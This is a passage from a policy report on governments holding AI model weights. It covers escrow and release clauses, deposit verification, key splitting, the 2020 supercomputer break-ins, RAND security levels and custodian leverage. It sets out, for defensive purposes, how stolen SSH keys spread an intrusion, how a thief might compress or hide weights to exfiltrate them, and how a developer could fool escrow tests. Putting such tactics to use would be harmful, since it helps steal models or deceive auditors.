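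The law firm Morgan Lewis (2014) describes release events as often the most contentious point in the bargaining. Developers seldom object to a release if they go out of business. They are warier of a release for poor maintenance, especially if the contract is vague about what they must maintain, and they usually resist one triggered by a takeover, because it could deter potential buyers of the company.

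When a customer asks for a release, the agent asks the developer whether it objects. According to Escode's *IDG research*, an interview about the escrow business that Iron Mountain used to run, the customer gets the deposit by default if the developer doesn't reply. If the developer objects, the agent generally does nothing until both sides agree or a judge or arbitrator decides. The agent doesn't investigate who is right, so a developer can delay a release just by objecting, and source code that arrives a year after the program broke may not be much help.

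The escrow agreement ends once the agent has processed a release, according to Escode's *Please release my software escrow*, so the customer must check beforehand that nothing is missing. After the release, the customer may use the code only to maintain the software it was already entitled to use. A ministry with this kind of clause could keep its own chatbot running but couldn't give the model to a start-up to build a business on.

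### When the developer goes bankrupt

In the United States, bankruptcy law can interfere with a release. When a company files for bankruptcy, the law freezes most attempts to take its property. The trustee, who manages its affairs for the creditors, may also reject contracts that both sides are still carrying out. In 1985 an appeals court let a bankrupt metal-finishing company cancel a licence that Lubrizol had already paid a significant sum for. Technology companies realised they could lose their licences in the same way, and Congress responded with section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code.

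The US Congress added this section in *Public Law 100-506* (1988). If the trustee rejects a licence, the licensee may either treat the contract as over and claim damages, or keep its rights for the rest of the contract if it keeps paying royalties. If it keeps them, the trustee can't interfere with any contractual right to get the material "from another entity", such as an escrow agent. The protection extends to agreements "supplementary to" the licence. These include escrow agreements, according to VITA's *Bankruptcy of supplier*, guidance for public buyers in Virginia.

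Section 365(n) protects licensees, so a government that funded a model would qualify only if the grant agreement included a licence. Meeker advises granting the licence at the start but allowing its use only after a release from escrow, since courts are reluctant to order a developer to grant one later.

The weights would also have to meet the 1988 definition of intellectual property, which covers trade secrets and copyrighted works. Weights that a developer has kept secret probably qualify as a trade secret, but copyright in numbers that a training process produced is less certain. Even if the weights qualify, the licensee keeps only the rights it had just before the bankruptcy and can't make the trustee provide support or new versions.

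Another part of the Code generally invalidates clauses that end or change a contract solely because one party has become insolvent. A trustee might use this rule to challenge a release clause that depends only on a bankruptcy filing. A clause triggered when the developer stops providing the service would be safer. Clauses triggered by bankruptcy alone may be valid under other countries' laws.

A government that already has a copy is in a stronger position. The US Department of Justice used case-tracking software from a company called Inslaw. In 1985, Inslaw filed for bankruptcy during a dispute over the Department's right to an enhanced version, which the Department then installed in 23 more offices. An appeals court held in 1991 that this didn't violate the bankruptcy freeze on Inslaw's property, because the Department already had the copies and claimed a right to use them. Inslaw could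 still sue for breach of contract, but only in other courts, while the Department kept using the software.

### How often customers need a deposit, and whether it works

Nobody appears to publish a count of releases from escrow. Mezrich's *Source Code Escrow* (2001) cited their infrequency as one reason escrow might be unnecessary. According to IDG Research Services' *How to Minimize Risk with a Software Vendor 'Prenup'* (2008), John Boruvka, who ran Iron Mountain's escrow business, said that customers mostly fear a vendor's bankruptcy but that more releases have followed a loss of support.

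Boruvka described two releases in the later interview. After a start-up ran out of money, a publishing company that depended on its software obtained the code and hired some of the start-up's engineers. A healthcare organisation obtained the code for its information system after another company bought the developer and stopped supporting the product. The publisher's experience is a warning for governments, because the publisher needed the engineers as well as the code.

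Many deposits are incomplete. Iron Mountain's *Results of CIO Survey Demonstrate Importance of Technology Escrow Verification* (2009) reports that 66 per cent were incomplete and that 92 per cent needed further input from programmers. Escode's *Escrow verification services FAQ* says that over 76 per cent of the deposits customers sent to Iron Mountain for analysis were incomplete. These figures come from a business that charges for checking deposits and benefits if unchecked ones sound risky. An "incomplete" deposit might lack only one common tool. Even so, Boruvka's remark that developers often leave out build instructions by accident is plausible, since their own staff rarely need to look them up.

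Agents sell several levels of verification. At the most basic level, the agent lists the files and confirms that it can read them. For more money, it compiles the source code and tests the resulting program. Escode's most thorough service rebuilds the customer's whole system in a new environment from the deposit alone, according to the company's *Independent Build & Replicate Verification*.

In IDG's survey, fewer than half of respondents whose agreements included verification (47 per cent) were very or extremely confident that they could run the software without the vendor, compared with 21 per cent of those without verification. Verification seems to help, although customers careful enough to pay for it may also be better prepared in other ways.

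### What a usable model deposit holds

Escode has over 9,000 customers, according to its owner TDR Capital (2026). But Meeker thinks escrow has become much rarer, partly because cloud services are nearly impossible to capture properly in a deposit. Most people use language models as cloud services, with web search, user accounts and other features around the model.

The model itself is easier to deposit than ordinary software in one respect, because nobody has to compile the weights. They still need several other things to work as they did on the developer's machines:

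| Item | Purpose | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold everything the model learned in training | There is no model to run |
| Tokenizer | Converts text into numbered tokens and back | The model receives the wrong numbers and produces nonsense |
| Configuration | Gives the number and size of the model's layers, its numerical precision and its format for conversations | The software can't load the weights correctly |
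| Serving code | Loads the model and handles many requests at once | Staff have to adapt other software, which may be much slower |
| Safety filters and standing instructions | Screen questions and answers, and tell the model how to behave | The model may answer requests that the live service refuses |
| Hardware requirements | State which processors the model needs, and how many | Staff may find out too late that they can't run it |

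The deposit should also contain test questions with recorded answers, so that staff can check whether they have set the model up correctly. Missing serving code would be a nuisance for common types of model, many of which free software can run, but a serious problem for a model with an unusual design.

The developer may not own everything in the deposit. Meeker describes this problem for ordinary software that includes another company's code. A developer that licenses its safety filter from another company might have no right to pass it on, and the state would then need that company's agreement too. Open-source components avoid this problem.

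If the government wants to be able to build a successor, as the Indian Navy does, the deposit also has to include the training data and code. A developer that trained on newspaper archives under license might not be allowed to deposit the archives.

### Checking that the deposit is the deployed model

A developer could lodge an older or weaker model, by mistake or to protect its business, and the files would look much the same.

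If the developer trains on government computers, the operator can record exactly which weights training produced by computing a cryptographic hash of the file as soon as training ends, before the developer takes a copy. SHA-256, a common hash function, reduces a file of any size to 64 characters, and changing a single weight gives a completely different result. When the deposit arrives, the escrow agent computes the hash again. If the two hashes match, the agent can be confident that the files are identical.

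Encryption complicates this check because an encrypted file has a different hash from the original, and an agent without the key can't distinguish an encrypted model from encrypted junk. To address this, the operator could test the model, then encrypt it in the developer's presence and record the hash of the encrypted file.

A matching hash doesn't show that the developer's customers are using the deposited model. Developers usually adjust a model after the main training, and may compress it to save money. The escrow agent therefore has to run the deposited model and compare its outputs with those of the live service.

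Identical models can still give different answers, because services usually choose each token partly at random and small rounding differences between machines can change the result. So the agent should ask the same question many times and compare how often each answer comes up. Suppose each is asked 1,000 times, and the deposited model answers "yes" 600 times and the live service 500 times. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 45, so the live service is probably using a different model or different settings.

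Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed a more thorough version of this test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers measurably different from those of the published weights. In trials, the test typically caught deliberate changes to a model about 77 per cent of the time with an average of ten answers per question, and more answers would make it more reliable.

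A developer that recognised the escrow agent's questions could use the deposited model to answer them and a different model to answer everyone else. The agent can make this harder by using ordinary customer accounts and asking questions that real customers might ask. The live service's filters and instructions also affect its answers, so the agent has to test the deposited model with the same ones.

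The check is cheap compared with training. Testing the larger Apertus model on four processors for a full day would cost about €290, at the hourly rate of €3 per processor assumed for public hosting.

Each later version needs a new deposit and a new test, because a small change to the weights can noticeably change how a model behaves. Storage is easy, since twelve versions of a 140 GB model take up 1.7 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. But developers may neglect to make new deposits, and Meeker says software deposits often no longer match the program the customer is using. Morgan Lewis recommends a fixed deadline after each update.

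The contract also has to specify whether the developer must deposit versions it later trains on its own machines. Without them, the deposit could be out of date within a year. Including them would place a lasting obligation on the developer in return for one-time help, so the developer would probably want an end date.

### A key that nobody can use alone

Escrow gives thieves another place to steal the model from, and an agent or official could open the deposit before a release event. Encrypting the deposit protects against both, but then somebody has to keep the key safe. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a key into shares so that, for example, any two of three holders can recover it together, but one alone learns nothing about it.

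The method works because two points fix a straight line but one point doesn't. Suppose the key is the number 7, and do all the arithmetic modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. Choose a random slope, here 3, to get the line

f(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11).

The key is the value of the line at x = 0. The shares are its values at 1, 2 and 3:

- The developer gets f(1) = 10.
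- The state gets f(2) = 13, which leaves 2.
- The escrow agent gets f(3) = 16, which leaves 5.

If the developer and the state combine their shares, they can calculate the slope as 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from x = 1 gives f(0) = 10 − 3 = 7, the key. If the developer has gone bankrupt and lost its share, the state and the agent can do the same with theirs. The slope is 5 − 2 = 3, and going back two steps from x = 2 gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11, the same key.

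The developer's share alone doesn't narrow down the key at all. A key of 0 would fit with a slope of 10, a key of 1 with a slope of 9, and so on through all eleven possibilities. A real key may have up to 78 digits and needs a correspondingly large prime in place of 11, but the calculation is the same.

This arrangement protects the deposit only until two holders combine their shares. Whoever then has the key can decrypt the weights and copy them as often as they like. The arrangement also lets the agent decide when the state and the developer disagree. If the agent's policy is to wait for a court order, splitting the key won't speed up a release.

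### Dividing or locking a running model

Splitting the key protects a stored copy, but Miljan Martic and colleagues proposed splitting the model itself in *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (2018). A neural network processes data in a series of layers, so the developer could hold some layers and the state could hold the rest. They would have to pass intermediate results to each other to get an answer, and either could stop the model by refusing. This would bind the developer only if the two had trained the model in separate parts from the start, because otherwise the developer would already have every layer.

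One party might also be able to retrain the missing layers for much less than it would cost to train the whole model. Martic and colleagues tested this on image-recognition networks and on agents that learned to play Atari games and move around simulated 3D spaces. Missing layers were harder to rebuild for the agents than for image recognition, and the difficulty depended more on which layers were missing than on how many weights they contained. The researchers thought splitting might work in some settings where training is very expensive, but their networks were tiny by today's standards, so it is unclear how well it would protect a large language model.

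Splitting the weights between two parties would also make a chatbot slower. If the parties' data centres take 10 milliseconds to exchange results and must do so for every token, a 500-token answer takes five seconds longer. Reuel and colleagues list shared governance of models as an open problem and warn that many of the tools they discuss are speculative.

Hardware enclaves are more developed. An enclave is a protected area of a processor that keeps data encrypted in memory so that the machine's operator can't read it. The chip can also sign a statement identifying the software it is running, and whoever holds the decryption key can withhold it unless that software is on an approved list. An escrow agent could then test a model, or a public host could run it, without being able to copy the weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) recommends this kind of protection against model theft,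 but notes that older hardware and checking these signed statements on a large scale still pose problems.

Enclaves are fast enough for practical use. In 2024 Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found that most typical language-model queries ran less than 7 per cent slower when Nvidia's H100 processor was in its protected mode. Enclaves offer weaker protection against someone with physical access to the machine. TEE.fail, an attack published in 2025, used equipment costing under $1,000 to intercept traffic between a server's processor and its memory. It extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, including in some cases the keys that sign statements certifying that a machine is protected. An attacker with those keys could pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. A government host has physical access to its own machines, so a developer that distrusts the host shouldn't rely on an enclave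 alone.

With model locking, the chips encrypt the weights, so the developer would never get a usable file without permission. This would amount to exclusive custody. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* acknowledges that some of its proposed mechanisms, particularly those that require hardware changes, are not ready for use. No AI processor on the market appears to offer model locking as described, so a government would probably have to wait for new chips and then buy them.

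### Which release events a public contract could define

The internet's domain name system already has release events that a public-interest body can enforce. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates domain names, has contracts with registries, the companies that run endings such as .shop. Registries must deposit copies of their registration data. If one is at risk of failing, ICANN can temporarily bring in a backup operator, according to ICANN's *Registry Operators*.

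According to Law Insider's *Emergency Thresholds*, the contract's weekly downtime limit is four hours for the system that finds websites' addresses and 24 hours for the directory of who registered each name. ICANN monitors the registries itself, and reaching any one limit could trigger a takeover, according to ICANN's *GDD Response to EBERO questions* (2017). The backup operator doesn't get the data until then, as ICANN (2011) told companies interested in the role. Backup operators must test their readiness at least once a year.

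Domain Incite reports that ICANN used this power to take over .nowruz, originally run by a company in Istanbul, after its directory was unavailable for too long. ICANN could act at its own discretion, whereas a commercial escrow agent usually withholds the material when the developer objects. A state that wanted to act as quickly would need a contract that let the developer challenge a release only after it had happened.

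Some events would be much easier to define for a model than others:

| Release event | How the state could establish it | Clear enough to enforce? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer stops trading | Court records or the company register | Yes |
| The service is down for 24 hours in a week | Automatic test questions, day and night | Yes |
| The developer misses a deadline for depositing a new version | The escrow agent's records | Yes, but the state gets only the older version |
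| The developer refuses to serve a public body at an agreed price | A written request and a price per token | Mostly, if the contract also fixes speed and usage limits |
| A foreign company takes control | Ownership records and a definition of control | Mostly, though developers will resist it |
| The model fails a safety test | A named test, pass mark and independent tester | Only if the contract specifies all of these |
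| The developer acts against the public interest | Someone's judgement | No |

The outage clause is probably the best place to start, because a computer can record evidence of an outage and a second copy of the weights solves the problem. A domain registry's backup operator takes over data and routine services, but a backup operator for a large model would need expensive processors at short notice. If the state ordered them only after the outage began, users could wait months.

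Releasing the deposit after a safety failure would let government staff examine the dangerous model, but the developer could keep selling access to its own copy, even if the contract defined the failure precisely. A right to inspect the deposit at any time would be more useful for safety, because the state could run the safety tests before a dispute began.

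## The 2020 break-ins at European supercomputers, and the security a public host needs

A developer that lets a public body hold its weights, whether in escrow or for a hosted service, has to trust that body to protect them from theft. In May 2020 intruders broke into research machines at public supercomputing centres across Europe, and several centres disconnected theirs while they investigated.

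### How one login led to the next

ARCHER, then Britain's national supercomputer, was among the first victims. SecurityWeek's *Crypto-Mining Campaign Hits European Supercomputers* lists many others, including three systems at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, machines in Munich and Dresden, and five clusters in Baden-Württemberg. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, which later helped develop Apertus, also detected malicious activity and cut off outside access.

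Researchers usually log in to these machines with SSH keys. The user creates two matching files, keeps the private one, and copies the public one to every machine they want to use. Anyone who gets the private file can log in as that user, unless a passphrase protects it. The standard program for creating keys prompts for a passphrase but accepts a blank one.

The security team of EGI, a federation of European research computing centres, found that the attackers used stolen SSH credentials to move from one victim to the next. It couldn't confirm how they had obtained the credentials, according to WeLiveSecurity (2020). TechRadar's *Hackers turn supercomputers into cryptocurrency mining rigs* reports that the security firm Cado studied samples of the malware and thought the logins came from university staff in Canada, China and Poland.

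Most of the centres published few details. The fullest account is the day-by-day one in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026), by James Davenport, who led the response at the University of Bath. Bath's staff started investigating on 12 May after an email about trouble at ARCHER. The next afternoon they concluded that intruders had compromised their own machine, Balena, and took it offline within the hour. It stayed offline for nine days, until 22 May.

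An ordinary login lets an intruder read only one user's files. On the British machines the intruders also gained administrator rights, which let them read everyone's. They left a disguised file that would give them those rights again, and probably a tool for editing the logs. Davenport says people without access to classified information still don't know which flaw the intruders used. Bath had to put Balena back into service without knowing whether it had fixed that flaw.

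The motive is also in doubt. EGI's team found that the intruders were using the machines to mine the cryptocurrency Monero, but Davenport and some colleagues suspect that the mining was camouflage. He told the university's leadership at the time that there was no evidence either way on whether the intruders had taken anything. A centre that held a company's unpublished weights would find it very hard to give that answer, because it couldn't get a copied file back and might never learn that a copy existed.

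### Why shared research machines are hard to protect

Davenport explains that British researchers start on a university machine, move up to regional and national ones, and collect accounts on as many as they can. Each account is a possible route from one centre to another. The SSH program also keeps a list of the machines a user has visited and can store instructions for reaching them, which Davenport considers very useful to an attacker. A centre's administrators can't check whether a user in another country has protected their private key.

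Infrequent updates are another weakness. Jobs on Balena could run for a week, so staff had to wait at least that long for the machine to empty before changing its software, and they updated it about once a year. The company that assembled the system had gone into liquidation. In this case prompt updates would probably not have helped, since the flaw seems to have been unknown to the people who could have fixed it.

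Research centres also have fast connections because their users move very large datasets. At ten gigabits per second, an intruder could copy a 140 GB model in under two minutes.

Bath's policy was to keep sensitive data off the machine. That was sensible for a university cluster, but a public host for closed weights can't follow it.

Some practices have improved. When ARCHER returned to service, users needed a password as well as a key with a passphrase, according to Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers*. Bath's newer system has two sets of login and job-management machines, so staff can update one while researchers use the other.

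The US standards agency NIST has written security guidance for supercomputers. *High-Performance Computing Security* (2024) describes a typical machine and the threats to it, and *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (2026) adapts 60 general security controls to these systems. The overlay starts from the "moderate" tier of federal controls, which suits research data better than a model that a foreign intelligence service wants.

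In July 2026 NIST also published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which the law firm Wiley Rein summarises in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The threats listed in the draft include other customers on the same machines, insiders, and attacks on the links between sites that train a model together. The draft is voluntary for private companies and leaves buildings and personnel to later work.

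The US Department of Energy (DOE), whose laboratories run some of the largest public AI machines, already pays for heavy physical protection. In its budget request for 2027, the DOE Office of Science includes data centres for the Genesis Mission, a government programme to use AI in science, among the facilities covered by its security programme, which provides armed guards. Guards would make it harder to steal a disk, but the 2020 intruders broke in remotely.

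The department's weapons laboratories also have rules for moving weights between sites. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia share a model called Chandler. Sandia Lab News (2025) reports that their computing executives signed a memorandum of understanding to let the laboratories exchange the model's weights.

### RAND's five levels

The security a host needs depends on who might try to steal the model. For a 2024 report on protecting weights from theft, the research organisation RAND interviewed 32 experts, identified 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels according to the attackers each should stop.

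| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login, fairly frequent software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights only on servers, monitoring of every copy |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard |
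| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | A hardware limit on outgoing data, four independent layers of defence |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Balena in 2020 would probably have failed SL1, because it let users log in with only a key and its staff updated it once a year. A centre that now follows NIST's new guidance should do considerably better, but SL4 requires compliance with a "high" federal standard, a tier above the one NIST built its guidance on.

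RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted a few dozen at most, which would be hard on a research machine with hundreds of users unless the weights were kept separately.

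### Where developers stand

Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on reaching SL5, estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3 in May 2025, and that some were well below that (*Security*, conference talk, 2025). Her estimate is informal, since the companies don't publish ratings. A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, put them broadly at SL3. The task force hopes companies will be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, according to its *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

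Developers have had security failures too. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes three in the spring of 2026 at Anthropic, a company with a large security budget and one of the world's most sought-after models. In March a badly configured website system revealed information about the model, Mythos, before its announcement. Later that month the company accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. In April an unauthorised group used a preview of Mythos on the day of its limited release, through access that a contractor had been given. The article doesn't report that anyone copied the weights.

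Nobody appears to have published ratings of government facilities on RAND's scale. A classified network like the one at Los Alamos is probably more secure than a commercial developer's, since SL5 requires protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence. An ordinary university supercomputer is probably less secure. So a developer can't judge a custody proposal until it knows which public machine the government would use.

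The security level a host needs also depends on the model. Criminals might steal GPT-NL to avoid paying for a licence, but a foreign intelligence service could download a better model for free, so SL3 might be enough for a model like GPT-NL. A state that took custody of the world's most capable model would have to plan for attacks by other states, and nobody has yet shown that they can defend a working service against those.

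### Slowing the copy

The host can use hardware to limit how fast data can leave, as in the weight enclaves described earlier. This works even if an intruder has administrator rights. At 100 megabits per second, copying a 140 GB file takes about three hours. The limit doesn't prevent theft, but it gives the host's staff more time to notice.

A chatbot can work within such a limit because its answers are short. An answer of 500 tokens is around 2,000 characters, or two kilobytes. The public service for 100,000 daily users in the earlier cost estimate had 24 servers, each producing up to two answers a second. At full speed, they would together send about 0.8 megabits per second. A service for a million users would need nearly eight megabits per second.

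| Limit on outgoing data | 140 GB model | Same model compressed to 35 GB | 14 GB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second (fast research link) | 2 minutes | 28 seconds | 11 seconds |
| 100 megabits per second | 3 hours | 47 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 8 megabits per second (1 million daily users) | 39 hours | 10 hours | 4 hours |
| 1 megabit per second (100,000 daily users) | 13 days | 3 days | 31 hours |

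A thief who can run programs next to the weights could compress the model first, at some loss of quality, and cut the time needed to copy it out from thirteen days to three. The limit gives small models little protection because their files aren't much larger than a day's answers, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* warns that the method depends on that difference in size. A popular service is also less protected because it has to raise the limit to serve more people.

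The time needed to copy the weights matters only if someone is watching. Bath dated the start of the attack on Balena to 3 May, ten days before it took the machine offline, and its staff began looking only because another centre was in trouble. At one megabit per second, an attacker could copy 108 GB in ten days, which is three quarters of the full model or three copies of the compressed one.

A thief who used the whole allowance would slow down everyone's answers, so staff should notice fairly quickly. One who used a tenth of it might not attract attention, but would need about a month to copy the compressed model and over four months to copy the original. The host can make this harder by comparing the total data leaving with the total size of the answers users receive, since a mismatch means something else is leaving. A thief might also hide pieces of the file inside answers, and the standard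 recommends checking for that.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits, which some thought extremely useful and inexpensive and others thought ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The sceptics have a strong case on a shared supercomputer, where a researcher would need three months to download one terabyte of climate data at one megabit per second. A public host would therefore need a separate machine for the weights. If the developer trained the model on the shared machine, the host would have to move the weights and delete the original copy before the limit could protect them.

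Anthropic limits outgoing data, but *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that it does so through its network, not through the dedicated hardware that SL4 requires. An intruder who takes over the equipment that controls the network may be able to change the network's settings. To change a hardware limit, they would have to get someone into the building.

Such a limit does not prevent distillation, because the distiller needs only the model's ordinary answers. The host can cap how many questions each customer asks, but a determined distiller can open many accounts.

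### What another copy adds to the risk

Critics of escrow can point out that it gives thieves a second target. RAND lists extra copies with weaker security among its 38 ways to steal model weights, and notes that one such copy can defeat an otherwise thorough defence. Suppose thieves have a 2 per cent chance each year of stealing the developer's copy and a 1 per cent chance of stealing the deposited copy. If the two risks are independent, the deposit raises the yearly chance of theft from 2 per cent to almost 3.

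That is a drawback, though a deposit is much easier to protect than a working model because nobody needs to use it. The agent can keep an encrypted disk in a vault with no network connection, and the parties can split the decryption key. The main risk comes when someone tests the deposit, because they have to decrypt the weights and load them onto a machine.

Exclusive custody doesn't have this problem, because the developer gives up its copy. In the same example, moving the only copy to the safer host would cut the risk from 2 per cent to 1. Moving it to a university cluster with a 5 per cent chance of losing the file would make the risk two and a half times as high as leaving it with the developer.

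The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) argues that AI data centres already concentrate so much value that they attract capable states as well as insiders. A national store holding a dozen companies' weights would attract them even more, and one corrupt administrator might be able to access every company's weights.

RAND nonetheless recommends keeping weights on a small number of closely watched systems, and a government can afford better guards for one site than for twelve. But RAND's argument is about copies of a single organisation's models, so it doesn't settle whether rival companies should share a store. The host could at least give each developer separate machines, keys and staff. That would lose some of the savings from sharing, but an intruder would have to break in again to reach each developer's models.

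Developers could lose their training methods as well as their weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that valuable methods are scattered across code, documents and people's memories, and that a thief can learn some of them from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. A company that trains on a government machine may expose its methods to the staff who run it. Limits on outgoing data don't protect against this, so a developer with secret training methods might prefer to train elsewhere and deliver only the finished model.

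### Governments lose secrets too

In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. Attackers built one of these tools into WannaCry, malicious software that infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, according to RAND's report. In 2017 WikiLeaks published a collection of CIA hacking tools. RAND cites both leaks as evidence that even organisations that invest heavily in security suffer severe breaches.

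A developer could reasonably doubt that a government would protect its weights when the NSA couldn't protect its own hacking tools, though such tools are harder to confine. They are small enough to be carried out on almost any device, and an agency has to send them to other people's computers to use them, while weights are huge and can be used without leaving the room. A limit on outgoing data speed that would delay the theft of a 140 GB model for days would let a one-megabyte tool through in eight seconds.

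This answer works less well against insiders. A jury later convicted a former CIA programmer of leaking the agency's collection, and someone with the right access can carry files out on a portable drive without using the network. RAND's experts agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. To reduce it, RAND's stricter security levels ban personal devices near the machines and require supervision for everyone who goes in. Weapons laboratories already do this routinely, but a university would find it very hard.

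Many national security experts told RAND that most of the sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. A government host might not discover a theft, or might keep it secret to avoid revealing what it knew about the thieves. A contract should require the host to tell the developer about any suspected breach within a fixed time. If the details are classified, the host should give them to a representative of the developer who has a security clearance.

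### Misuse by the custodian

All these measures depend on the host trying to protect the model, but the host may also want to use it. Staff with access to the unencrypted weights could run a private copy without the developer's filters, usage limits or refusals. A security service in the same government might want such a copy, particularly if the developer had turned down its requests.

There doesn't appear to be a public case of a government misusing weights it held for somebody else. That isn't very reassuring, because few governments hold any and the uses most likely to cause a dispute are secret. An older parallel is the Inslaw case, in which the US Department of Justice kept installing software while its right to that software was in dispute.

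RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic operations. A public host there would presumably be easier to pressure than a private company, because its director and budget both depend on the government.

The developer can ask the host to require approval from two people at different organisations for any access to the weights, and to send a record of every use to an outside auditor, who can compare it with the electricity and processor time consumed. That comparison would reveal a hidden service for thousands of people, but probably not a few hundred hidden questions a day. Giving a court or an independent regulator part of the decryption key would protect an encrypted deposit, but not a public service, because its machines have to use the decrypted weights all day.

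Developers can also misuse their models, and a private company may have fewer outside checks than a public laboratory. But a developer that keeps its weights can refuse a government request and say so publicly, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. If the state holds the only usable copy, it doesn't need the developer's agreement. A developer worried about this would want to see how the state uses the model, but the military is unlikely to allow that on a classified network.

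## How much leverage custody gives, and how fast it fades

A state that holds the only usable copy of a model can run it, study it or shut it down without asking the developer. This control gives the state leverage over the developer only if the developer would lose something it values and couldn't replace cheaply.

### Who could do what

| Case | Who could stop it | Who could run it | Who could inspect the weights | Who had the right to publish it |
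|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight | NHS England | Researchers NHS England admits | The same researchers, inside the secure environment | Nobody without NHS England's consent |
| GPT-NL | Nobody, once customers have copies | TNO and its licensed customers | TNO, and customers within their licences | TNO and its partners |
| Apertus | Nobody | Anyone with the hardware | Anyone | Already public |
| Sarvam's models before March 2026 | Sarvam | Sarvam, and the government if Sarvam gave it a copy | Sarvam | Sarvam |
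| o3 at Los Alamos | OpenAI and the laboratories, each for its own copy | OpenAI and the laboratories | OpenAI, and the laboratories if the licence and any encryption allow | OpenAI |
| Claude Gov | The Department of War, for its installed copies | Anthropic, the Department and its contractors | Anthropic (the Department's rights are not public) | Anthropic |
| A model in escrow, before a release event | The developer | The developer | The developer, and the agent while checking the deposit | The developer |

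Foresight is the only model here that a public body could stop completely, because all its copies are on that body's system. Los Alamos can delete its copy of o3, but that wouldn't affect OpenAI's customers.

The other powers depend more on contracts. Los Alamos had both a copy of o3 and a licence to run it, while India's ministries were guaranteed only a licence. The last column covers only legal rights, but in practice anyone with an unencrypted copy could post it online. TNO therefore has to trust its customers not to do this, while NHS England doesn't have to trust its researchers in the same way.

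What a company would concede to get its model back depends on what it could do if it refused.

### The most a developer would concede

Suppose a state provides $50 million worth of compute, keeps the finished model on its own machines, and later threatens to shut the model down unless the developer gives hospitals a discount. The developer could refuse and train an equivalent model elsewhere. It could also move its customers to an open model, or drop the product. It won't concede more than the cheapest of these would cost it:

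L ≤ min(R + mP, A + nP + D, V)

- L is the value of the most the developer would concede.
- R is the cost of training an equivalent model elsewhere, and m is the number of months that takes.
- P is the monthly profit from the model in custody.
- A is the cost of adapting an open model, n is the number of months that takes, and D is the profit the developer loses afterwards if the open model is worse.
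- V is all the profit the developer still expects from the model in custody.

Suppose the model earns $1 million a month in profit. If retraining it a year after the original run costs $16.7 million and takes four months, the developer also loses $4 million in profit, for a total of $20.7 million. If the developer could instead adapt an equally good open model in a month for $1 million, it would lose only $2 million, so the upper bound on custody's leverage would fall by about nine tenths. If no open model were good enough but the product had only a year of sales left, the developer would give up the remaining $12 million in profit, because retraining would cost it $20.7 million.

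The formula probably overstates the state's leverage, because the lost income matters only when the threat comes as a surprise. A developer that agrees to custody knows from the start that the state might shut the model down. It can train a replacement while the first model still brings in income, and most developers are working on their next model anyway.

The bound also applies to the total of everything the developer concedes from then on. A state that could extract $2 million in total can't extract that much every year, because a developer that expected more demands would leave.

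Even when custody gives little leverage, it can still secure small demands. A developer would probably agree to a $200,000 safety test, because the test costs much less than moving to another model, but it would refuse to stop selling to its biggest customer.

Some start-ups couldn't raise $16.7 million on any terms. Such a company might concede more than the formula implies for a richer one, but a state that pressed hard could bankrupt the company whose product it had paid for.

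### How fast retraining gets cheaper

The cost R falls over time because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute. Estimates of the rate vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that puts it at a factor of two to six a year. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, gives a range of three to 60.

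The highest estimates of how fast training compute requirements fall come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for international limits on AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a 16- to 60-fold fall a year, based on models from 2023 to 2025 and including the adjustments developers make after the main stage of training. It compares this with a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, which used data from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for the main stage fell about threefold a year.

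| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Cost after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | $35.4 million | $25 million | $12.5 million |
| 3 times | $28.9 million | $16.7 million | $5.6 million |
| 6 times | $20.4 million | $8.3 million | $1.4 million |
| 16 times | $12.5 million | $3.1 million | $0.2 million |
| 60 times | $6.5 million | $0.8 million | $0.01 million |

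The table assumes that the price of computing stays the same. Cheaper processors would lower these costs further.

The bottom row implies that anyone could repeat a $50 million training run for about $14,000 two years later, which is hard to believe. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, thought MIRI's figure was too high, but also thought threefold was too low for a developer catching up with an existing model. Estimates based only on the main training stage leave out later improvements and distillation, and a developer locked out of its own model could use both.

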